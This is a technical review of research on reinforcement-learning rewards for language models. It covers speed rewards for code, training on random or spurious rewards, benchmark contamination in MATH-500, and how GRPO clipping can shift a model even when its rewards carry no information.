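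Much of the added speed came from modest changes. Another language model classified the differences between the best programs from the speed-trained CWM and those from the ordinary version. It attributed the speed-trained model's advantage to faster reading and writing of data in 47% of the classified comparisons, and to small savings such as tighter loops in 34%. Only 13% involved an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly with input size, versus 22% when the best human solutions were compared with the ordinary model's. (The summary on Chambon and colleagues' page at Meta gives 14% and 28%.) These labels are rough, since the judging model identified the faster program only 68% of the time. The speed-trained models also tended to remove class wrappers and other structure that slows a program slightly but that a larger project might need.

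### If the timing service slows down

Chambon's team also recalculated CWM 32B's scores as if the timing service had become faster or slower since it timed the human solutions. On a slower service, the speed-trained model's lead over the ordinarily trained one grew to between 100% and 200%, depending on the threshold. On a much faster service, the lead fell to about 15% at the fastest-half threshold and 50–60% at the fastest-tenth threshold.

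The large percentages partly reflect a shrinking baseline. When every new program looks slower, the ordinary model's programs drop below the cutoff sooner, so even a modest lead becomes large in relative terms. The models had also finished training with normal timing before the test, so the result shows only that their advantage survives a badly calibrated clock at evaluation, which is easier than learning from one.

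### More solved problems and more very slow programs

*Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO and measured running times to train a three-billion-parameter model to improve existing programs over several rounds. The share of test problems for which the model wrote a program slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. But the share it failed to solve fell from 72% to 38%, and many of the slow programs may therefore have replaced wrong ones.

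The trained model wrote more very slow programs, and this is not fully explained by its solving more problems. Such programs made up about 1% of the original model's correct solutions and 12% of the trained model's. An untrained seven-billion-parameter model solved nearly as many problems as the trained model but was slower than every human on only 0.67% of them. Du and colleagues attribute the increase to wider exploration, which also produced more programs faster than any human's.

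The reward probably contributed. It adds points for format, correctness and speed, but gives no speed points to a failing program. A correct program can lose at most 0.3 points for being slow, while fixing a failing program earns 0.75 points more than failing again, so even a very slow solution always scores higher than none. The top-30% cutoff has the opposite weakness, because it gives a reliable but slow program no reward for being correct.

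Du and colleagues also suggest that moderate timing noise can help GRPO, because it keeps rewards within a group from becoming identical. They did not test this by varying the noise. If all the programs in a group were equally good, the noise would make the update point in a random direction.

### Beyond short contest programs

All three teams trained models on short, self-contained Python exercises. These programs take little compute to run many times, and popular problems come with many human solutions for comparison. Large software projects usually lack both advantages. Their tests can take minutes and depend on a network or a database, and there may be only one existing version of the code to compare against. Chambon and colleagues suggest ranking programs against generated solutions instead of human ones, but the quality of those solutions would then affect the reward.

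Their experiments also leave out memory use, programs in several languages and long sessions in which an agent repeatedly edits and times its code. Such an agent could see the noisy timings while it works and might keep a change because of one lucky measurement. Models still have room to improve at speeding up large projects. In a 2025 benchmark of real software repositories, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speedup that experts did.

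## Training on coin-flip rewards

A grader that flips a coin has a J of 0, and a small model trained at that level in *Rate or Fate?* barely improved. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that coin-flip rewards raised another model's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

Other teams have since examined whether the model really became better at mathematics. Much of the gain seems to come from an unsuitable starting prompt and from test problems the model had probably seen before.

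### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model with seven billion parameters. They used GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of math problems, with 16 answers per problem and no KL penalty. Only the rule for earning a reward of 1 changed between runs. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and it solved 49.4% of them before training.

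| Reward | What earns a 1 | Score after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer matches the answer key | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | The answer matches that most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 70.8% | +21.4 |
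| Format | The answer contains anything in the box where the final result belongs | 63.2% | +13.8 |

The incorrect, random and format rewards give little or no credit for correctness, and researchers call such rewards spurious. Random rewards are the most extreme kind because they don't depend on the answer at all.

With 500 problems, the standard error of each score is about two points, so luck on the test cannot explain a 21-point gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) and also found that random and incorrect rewards clearly raised the model's score.

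Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random, instead of half, eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points, while rewarding none had no effect. At 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups contain a rewarded answer. Each training step used 64 problems, so on average only about one group per step affected training.

With random rewards, GRPO reinforces the rewarded answers and penalizes the rest. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalized ones, and the two effects cancel on average. The high share of correct answers therefore doesn't by itself explain why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping, which the next section examines.

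Shao and colleagues kept the headline figures of 21.4 and 29.1 points when they revised the paper in February 2026, and both appear in *Spurious Rewards* as published at the ICML conference that year. However, they changed their interpretation. In the first version, they suggested that training was bringing out useful reasoning that the model had learned earlier. In the revised version, they warn that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

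### Models and tests where the gains disappeared

Shao and colleagues gave the same training to eight more models, including several versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2. With spurious rewards, the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse. Even Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, did not clearly improve with the random reward, though it did with every other reward.

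The gains also shrank on new problems. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 hard problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which the organizers wrote after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, so the largest gain was little more than one extra problem.

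### Reasoning in Python

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. For a question about the distance between two points, it correctly predicted the output as 10.816653826391969 and then converted this to the exact answer, 3√13. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it.

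Training with spurious rewards made the model include code in its answers more often. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. With correct rewards, that share rose at first, then fell as the model became better at reasoning in words.

The shift toward answers with code can account for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the score from 49.4% to about 59%. This estimate assumes that code helps equally on problems the model used to answer without it, but it may help more there. When Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model scored 64.4%.

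Prompting for code had the opposite effect on models without this skill. It cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its answers without prompting. Those answers were less accurate than its others (39.9% against 61.5%), so using code more often would not help it.

Shao and colleagues also raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". Almost the same rule ruined arithmetic in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Whether a useless reward does harm depends on what the model tends to do when it follows the rule.

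Habits other than writing code are also involved. In a further test, only answers without the word "python" could earn a reward. The format reward then stopped working, as expected, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math models also tend to get stuck repeating themselves, and rewarding answers without heavy repetition improved them too.

### Was the starting score too low?

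Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including this one, and argued that most understated how well the models did before training. Other published evaluations had put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH-500. From that baseline, random rewards raise the score by about 7 points instead of 21. They also argue that if training mainly teaches a model to cope with the test's format, better prompts and settings could achieve the same thing without training.

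The objection is incomplete because a better prompt might also raise the trained model's score, in which case the gain would remain. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the models before and after training with the same settings.

Shao and colleagues did so with five prompts. The table shows how the untrained model performed with each and how often the checker could read its final answer.

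| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt from the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Prompt from the Sober Reasoning project | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

After training, the runs with the first three prompts reached similar scores. The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* presents the results as robust across prompts. That is a fair description of the final scores, but it also supports the objection, because if runs reach about the same score whatever the prompt, training adds less when the prompt is better. With the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt and a final score near 70.8%, the gain from random rewards would be about 8 points.

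The Latin text brought the untrained model to within two points of the model trained on random rewards. Some of that gain may be luck, since randomly chosen filler text did not always help. Readability does not explain the differences between prompts, because the prompt with the most readable answers ranked only third in accuracy.

Wu and colleagues found a larger effect from removing the chat template, the fixed markers and instructions that surround a question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so it had not been trained on conversations in this format. With the template, it solved 50.6% of MATH-500. Without the template and with no further training, it solved 72.2% when it always chose the most likely next word, and 68.5% on average when it sampled its answers.

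On MATH-500, random rewards therefore raised the model's score to roughly what it would have been without the template, while correct rewards raised it about six points above the best untrained score. Training on coin flips did change the model, but a different test setup could have provided nearly all of the same gain without training.

### Test problems the model had seen

The untrained model may also do well on MATH-500 because it has memorized some of the problems. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

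| Benchmark | Problems | Completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed exactly by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (a US mathematics contest) | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen completed the wording of more than half of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but did not do so for any problem from the two sets that appeared after its release. It could not have guessed the wording of so many problems, so the older benchmarks must have been in its training data. Random rewards helped on AIME 2024, which shows signs of this leak, but hardly helped on AIME 2025, which shows none.

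Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text. Wu and colleagues compare this with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, which overstates the difference, because that Llama model solved only 1.6% of the problems with the full text. The instruction-tuned version, a fairer comparison, solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones. It kept about a third of its score, while Qwen kept about three quarters.

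These tests show that the model knew the problems, but they don't show that random rewards worked by making it recall the answers. The model may instead have memorized worked solutions with Python code and learned a general method from them. Shao and colleagues found that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which recalling answers would not allow. But when they retold the questions as different stories, it stopped using code. Memory of answers and memory of worked solutions probably both play a part.

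### Problems that no model had seen

To remove the effect of memorization, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either 700 five-step problems or 700 ten-step problems, and used another 300 of the same length for validation.

Exact answers were too rare to provide a useful reward, so they gave partial credit for close ones:

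reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

If the right answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.1 gets a reward of about 0.95 and an answer of 8,600 gets about 0.5. Close answers get partial credit, but precise calculation still has a large advantage.

With this reward, the model improved steadily, and its average eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or incorrect rewards, training was unstable and brought little or no gain, and any gain shrank as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Performance quickly collapsed when the reward was reversed so that worse answers earned more.

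Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main reason for the gains on MATH-500. The experiment supports part of that claim by showing that a strong mathematics model does not automatically improve with random rewards. But the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. They need long, exact calculation and leave less room to gain by choosing a better method, so a habit such as writing code might help less on them even if the model had memorized none of MATH-500.

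Later work also found gains on new problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 with random rewards and tested them on generated mathematics problems. One checkpoint, saved shortly after the developers switched to more carefully chosen training data, scored 13.5% before this training. Across 16 training runs on a fixed set of answers written by an earlier checkpoint, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run ended at 80.0%.

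That run contributed 66.5 of the 72 points that the 16 runs gained, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. When the answers came from the later checkpoint itself, the average gain was 13.7 points and the best run reached 57.0%. Leaked test problems cannot explain these results, but a typical run gained far less than the best one.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that random rewards can help without contamination, noting that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The model therefore probably had not memorized the training problems, but it could still have memorized the test problems, which matter more for the score.

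### Tracing memorized answers inside the model

Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for the memorized answers inside a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards. They first measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text a low probability. As training with incorrect rewards continued, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the complete text rose. The model became better at producing those answers but worse at predicting text in general. In Llama, both perplexities rose.

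The team then selected questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, and treated them as leaked. When they put the original parameters back into part of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on these MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. Doing the same with layers 21 and 22 lowered it by 6 points. Neither change had much effect on questions the model had answered correctly all along, or on LiveMathBench. Yan and colleagues conclude that the middle layers trigger the recall of memorized answers and the later ones adapt to that signal.

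The selected questions are weaker evidence of leakage than they seem. The team chose them because the original model had got them wrong, but the same model answered 78% of them correctly in this test. Many of the original failures therefore probably came from chance or from the test setup. The same selection effect makes a best-scoring checkpoint look too good. After accounting for it, about 20 points remain that could be due to training.

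Another experiment by Yan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many gains depended on memory. They trained a detector for signs of leakage in layer 19, and halved the activity of 50 neurons whenever the detector flagged a question. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, the detector flagged 79, and 19 of those became wrong again, so at least about 15% of these gains depended on this mechanism. The other 109 answers stayed correct, either because halving the neurons' activity suppressed only some of the memory or because those gains came from something else, such as a better answer format. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 LiveMathBench problems.

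The trained models improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and they improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the improvement came from format.

### Random rewards as a control

A rising test score does not prove that the grader is informative. Shao and colleagues recommend comparing new training methods with runs that use random or format rewards, and testing them on several model families. They reran two published methods that need very little feedback, one of which trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed to improve models from other families.

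Suppose a team trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new judge model, and the trained model's MATH-500 score rises from 49.4% to 73%. That is a gain of almost 24 points, but a run with random rewards reaches 70.8%, so the judge improves on random rewards by only about 2 points, which is within the noise of the test. Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, so this judge provides much less useful information than an answer key.

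The control run should use the same training prompts as the real run and differ from it only in the information the reward carries. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards can help when all the prompts are about mathematics but damage the model when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects.

Replacing real grades with fair coin flips also changes the size of the updates. On a hard prompt, a real grader's rare passes get much larger advantages than a fair coin usually produces. Shuffling the real grades among the answers in each group matches real training more closely, because it keeps the number of passes the same while making it random which answers get them.

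Real graders usually fail answers they cannot parse, so they also teach the model to use the right format, whereas a random reward does not. A separate run with a format reward shows how much of the gain comes from learning the format.

The control needs as many seeds as the method it checks, because a single run like those of Mao and colleagues would probably have shown no effect. Running that many seeds takes a lot of compute, since each run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight processors.

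Testing the untrained model with several prompts, with and without the chat template, takes far less compute and would have revealed most of the problem with the 49.4% baseline. Using OLMo 3 also helps, because Clay and colleagues report that its scores do not rise when it is trained on random rewards, so a gain is easier to attribute to the grader.

The choice of test also matters because the untrained model already scored 72.2% on MATH-500 without the template, which left little room for accurate grading to show an advantage. Correct rewards outperformed spurious ones more clearly on the AIME 2025 problems, which the model could not have memorized.

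## Why coin-flip rewards can change a model

When a coin flip decides every reward, the updates from REINFORCE or GRPO cancel out on average. Yet random rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B a great deal. Clipping may be part of the reason, because it can stop the updates from cancelling on average. Luck may also play a part, because the updates in any single run don't have to cancel. The outcome also depends on what the model could do before training.

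### The average update is zero

For a sampled answer y, the REINFORCE update is α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x). If the reward r has nothing to do with the answer, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

average update = α × (average r − b) × average of ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is always zero. Averaging over the policy's answers weights each one by its probability π, and π × ∇ log π equals ∇π. Summing ∇π over every possible answer gives the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. This holds for any fixed baseline and any share of rewarded answers.

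The same proof covers GRPO, with the advantage in place of (r − b), because advantages that come from random rewards don't depend on the answers either. Mao and colleagues point out that the updates also cancel for a fixed set of answers. In a group of four, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 give advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 are equally likely and produce the opposite update. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore can't push the model in a consistent direction on its own.

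A single run, however, gets only one sequence of coin flips. Its updates add up to a random movement that grows with the square root of the number of updates, as in a bandit with two equally good arms. Mao and colleagues calculate that the spread of the updates depends on the model's answers. The flips change nothing if the model answers a prompt the same way every time, because the pushes on identical answers cancel, but if it alternates between working in words and writing code, they can change how often it uses each.

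A model's average behaviour can change even when the average update is zero, because probabilities don't change in proportion to parameters. Suppose a model uses one method in 90% of its answers, and an update raises or lowers the log-odds of that method by 1 with equal chance. The method's share becomes either 96% or 77%, which averages 86%. Mao and colleagues note that such second-order effects can raise or lower performance, depending on the model.

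### How clipping changes the average

GRPO often makes several updates with one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far those updates can move the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the answer. For a limit ε and an advantage A, the objective for that token is

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip replaces any value outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. With ε = 0.2, a positive advantage has no further effect once the token's probability is more than 20% above its old value. A negative advantage has no further effect once the probability is more than 20% below it. The table shows the average push when the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal chance.

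| Ratio ρ | Push if A = +1 | Push if A = −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Shao and colleagues compare a rare token with a common one. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has a permitted range of 0.016 to 0.024. If earlier updates from the same batch have raised it to 0.025, the average push is downwards, even though the rewards are pure coin flips. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1. Clipping therefore can't push this token down on average, but it can push it back up if its probability falls below 0.68.

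Clipping probably has little effect on the common token, because its log-odds must fall by 0.98 to reach the lower limit. The rare token's log-odds need to rise by only 0.19 to reach the upper limit, or fall by 0.23 to reach the lower one. So clipping acts mostly on rare tokens, and it undoes their gains slightly more often than their losses. Common tokens would benefit indirectly, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

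This pull should help a model only if the model gives most of its probability to useful habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate when it wrote code. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo 2 fine-tuned on example answers, wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were correct, compared with 40% of its answers in words.

### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with the effect of clipping removed in three ways. The first was to delete the clipping step from the code. The other two made only one update per batch of answers, either by using all 1,024 answers at once or by generating an eighth as many. With a single update, ρ is still 1, so clipping has no effect.

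With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens, the share of answers containing code, and the test score all rose during training. Without clipping, the token probabilities stayed about the same. Across several seeds, the runs with one update per batch barely changed from their starting scores. The runs without clipping varied enormously, with some reaching high scores by chance and others getting worse. On average, none of the three methods produced a meaningful gain.

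The runs with one update per batch are a weak comparison because they made only an eighth as many updates. A random walk with an eighth as many steps travels about a third as far, so these runs might have stayed flat for that reason alone. The runs with the clipping step deleted are a fairer test. Some of them improved a lot, so clipping is not necessary for a gain, though it may make one more likely.

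The team's runs that rewarded only one answer in a thousand also eventually gained 15 to 20 points, which is hard to explain by clipping alone. The average push in the formula is proportional to how often an answer gets a positive advantage, multiplied by the average size of that advantage. With fair coins and groups of 16, this product is about 0.48. With one reward per thousand answers, it is about 0.004, less than a hundredth as large. Optimizers often enlarge small updates, which could make up for some of the difference, but luck may also have played a larger part in these runs.

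In the first version of their paper, Shao and colleagues called the clipping explanation a conjecture and left the exact mechanism to future work. They are more confident in the 2026 revision, where they write that clipping "can amplify high-prior behaviors", meaning those the model was already likely to produce.

### Four learning rules on the same random rewards

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used four learning rules, RLOO, PPO, GRPO and REBEL, to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. REBEL takes pairs of answers and trains the model so that the change in their relative probability matches the difference in their rewards. Performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL but changed considerably, in either direction, with PPO and GRPO, which use clipping. With GRPO, the model improved on one seed and got worse on another.

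A simpler test used a two-armed bandit instead of a language model. Both arms had the same average reward, but GRPO drifted towards the arm the policy had favoured at the start, while REINFORCE did not. This is good evidence that GRPO itself can introduce a bias, since a bandit has no memorized problems or reasoning skills that could explain the drift.

The language model results are less clear. A steady pull towards existing behavior should move most seeds the same way, so a gain on one seed and a loss on another look more like random movement. Oertell and colleagues blame shortcuts such as clipping and normalization. By the proof above, normalization cannot bias the average update under random rewards, but it makes updates larger. In a group of 16 with eight rewarded answers, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, while RLOO's are about +0.53 and −0.53. If both rules used the same learning rate,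 RLOO's random movement would be little more than half as large, which may partly explain why its scores stayed flat.

### How strong is the pull from clipping?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* challenges the clipping explanation with experiments and a calculation. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with the same data, learning rate and clipping limit that Shao and colleagues used. Across several independent runs, scores sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. The upper clipping limit affected only about 0.1% of tokens and never more than 0.2%.

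The paper then compares the typical size of the unclipped part of the objective with an upper bound on how much the upper clipping limit can change the objective. With the settings of these runs, the unclipped part is at least 17 times larger. The paper concludes that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

The calculation is inconclusive because it compares sizes and ignores direction. The ordinary part averages zero over the coin flips, so a smaller part that always pointed the same way would eventually add up to more. If that part were one seventeenth as large, this would take about 290 updates, and the 300 training steps by Shao and colleagues contained 2,400. The part from clipping probably points in a less consistent direction and may be far below the bound, so its effect could also be negligible. The runs that got worse with clipping are stronger evidence against the explanation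 than the bound is.

### Clipping and confidence

Clipping seems to affect how varied the model's answers are. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, so a confident model has low entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that entropy fell steadily in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how clipping can do this even when the rewards contain no information. To a first approximation, the unclipped updates cancel, leaving only the effect of the two limits. The upper limit pushes token probabilities down on average, which makes rare tokens rarer and lowers entropy if the tokens there are rarer than average. The lower limit pushes probabilities up on average, which brings rare tokens back and raises entropy. The net effect depends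 on which limit the tokens reach more often. With equal limits of 20%, rare tokens reach the upper one slightly sooner, which fits the falling entropy in the clipped runs.

Without clipping, the effect of random rewards depends on how strongly the policy already favours one option. *Exploration vs Exploitation* shows that, for a policy with two options, a random-reward update lowers entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and raises it above that. So a policy that strongly favours one answer becomes more varied, as in the coin-flip example, where the probability of the likelier answer fell from 90% to 86% on average.

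Scores could rise whether entropy rose or fell. For example, without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the answers of a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. At around step 150, however, the updates became extremely large and performance collapsed. Clipping is meant to prevent such collapses, and the paper describes it mainly as a stabilizer.

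Greater confidence can also fail to help. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping on harder problems from past AIME contests brought little improvement after 20 passes through the data. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved steadily at the start of training on the same problems. The paper suggests that stronger models already put most of their probability on correct solutions, so concentrating it further helps them. On problems too hard for a model, the same process can concentrate probability on wrong solutions.

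### Does a more accurate model lose less?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* gives another reason why stronger models might benefit, which it calls reward misalignment. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, adds up the results for the correct answers, and measures how much the coin flips reduce this total. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, accurate grading gives a total of n(1 − n/G). The next table applies the paper's formulas to groups of 16.

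| Correct answers in the group | Total with accurate grades | Average total with coin flips | Standard deviation with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

The paper defines damage as the difference between the first total and the coin-flip total. Above eight correct answers, the average damage shrinks as the model gets better, and a smaller share of it comes from groups where coin flips give more rewards to wrong answers than they take from correct ones. The paper concludes that stronger models are more likely to improve.

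That conclusion does not follow from the formula. The average damage always equals the full gain that accurate grading would have given, so a strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. The average push does not favour the correct answers in any row. The formula can explain why coin flips disturb a strong model less, but not why its score rises.

By this formula, even the effect on stability is modest. The paper reports much smoother training for models that score around 70% than for those around 50%, but the random variation would be only about 8% smaller. A model that is right 30% of the time would also be as stable as one that is right 70% of the time.

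### Whether the model can already do the task

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that random rewards help only with tasks the model can already do. They measure this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and describe a high pass@k as strong model–task alignment. A model may have a high pass@k even if its single attempts are often wrong.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on mathematics problems or logic puzzles. The table shows test scores as percentages. Operation and Counterfactual are two categories of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tests. BBH and SynLogic are also collections of reasoning tasks.

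| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: random rewards | Qwen: correct rewards | Llama: before | Llama: random rewards | Llama: correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Counterfactual | 17.2 | 30.8 | 79.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 38.6 | 32.1 | 49.1 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 10.2 | 42.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |

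By their measure, Qwen was strong on mathematics, and both models were strong on Operation and Counterfactual. Scores rose with random rewards in all of these cases. Neither model could complete the wording of a single Operation problem from a partial prompt, so memorized test problems probably don't explain the gains there. Both models were weak on BBH by the same measure, and random rewards lowered their scores on it.

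Random rewards also raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points, although the paper counts SynLogic as a weak match. Starting accuracy on single attempts would have been a poor predictor of improvement, since Qwen got worse on BBH, where it began at 45.2%, and improved on Counterfactual, where it began at 17.2%. The table also gives only one score per setting, with no range across seeds. Shao and colleagues found no clear gain from random rewards for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, whereas the gain in this experiment was 16.7 points. The different training methods could explain this gap, but so could luck.

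The same experiments included training that only made the model more confident in its own answers. It raised Qwen's MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 70.8%, almost as much as correct rewards did, and its Operation score from 27.2% to 67.2%, but lowered its BBH score by 7.7 points. This supports the idea that a model can improve on some tasks by concentrating on what it already does well.

### The same answers and rewards, but different models

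Mao and colleagues prove that training with coin-flip rewards does not depend on the answer key. Because nothing in the training uses the key, two runs with the same starting model, prompts and random numbers produce the same answers, coin flips and updates at every step, even if every answer in one run's key is wrong.

Accuracy can still change. The prompts still contain the problems, and the model still has whatever skills it had before. Mao and colleagues define reachability as how far a model can improve under a given kind of training in a limited number of steps.

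To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its answers, one experiment trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards. One was the checkpoint from the previous section, saved shortly after the switch to more carefully chosen data, and the other was an earlier one from the end of the main pretraining. The answers came from one checkpoint or the other, and each combination of trained checkpoint and answer source had 16 runs.

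| Source of the answers | Checkpoint in training | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

In each pair of rows with the same source, the coin flips rewarded exactly the same wrong answers. The later checkpoint still gained more, so the number of wrongly rewarded answers can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. Both checkpoints also gained more from the later one's answers, and the reward-misalignment model could still help explain this effect of the source.

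In a separate experiment, each model generated its own answers and trained for 500 steps, with eight seeds for random rewards and four for correct ones. Very early in pretraining, neither reward had much effect. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. So random rewards can fail even when the model is able to learn the task from correct ones.

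At the later checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, close to the starting accuracy of 13.5%. Across the 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

### What the prompts contribute

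Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and write the final answer in a set format. The other used an entirely random prompt. They trained another OLMo 2 checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, with 32 seeds for each version.

When the prompts kept the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5%, even though the model never saw a real problem during training. With fully random prompts, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction alone seems to have brought out the model's mathematical habits, which the random updates could then strengthen.

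This agrees with the calculation of how updates spread, in which the prompts determine the range of answers and therefore the directions the model can move in. It also fits Clay and colleagues' results with mathematics prompts and broader ones. When Qwen2.5-Math trained on prompts from WildChat, a collection of general chatbot conversations, random rewards hardly improved its MATH score and lowered its AMC score.

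Mao and colleagues suggest that the model might improve only by learning to produce its answers more reliably, without understanding the problems any better.

### Which explanations can hold together

The papers conflict most clearly over clipping. Shao and colleagues found consistent gains with it and none on average without it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used the same model and nearly the same settings but found declines with clipping and gains without it. This disagreement could come from using too few seeds. If the runs varied as much as they did with OLMo 2, where half improved greatly and half didn't, a handful of runs would reveal little about the effect of clipping. Distinguishing a 50% chance of a large gain from an 80% chance would take about 40 runs with clipping and 40 without, far more than any of these published comparisons used.

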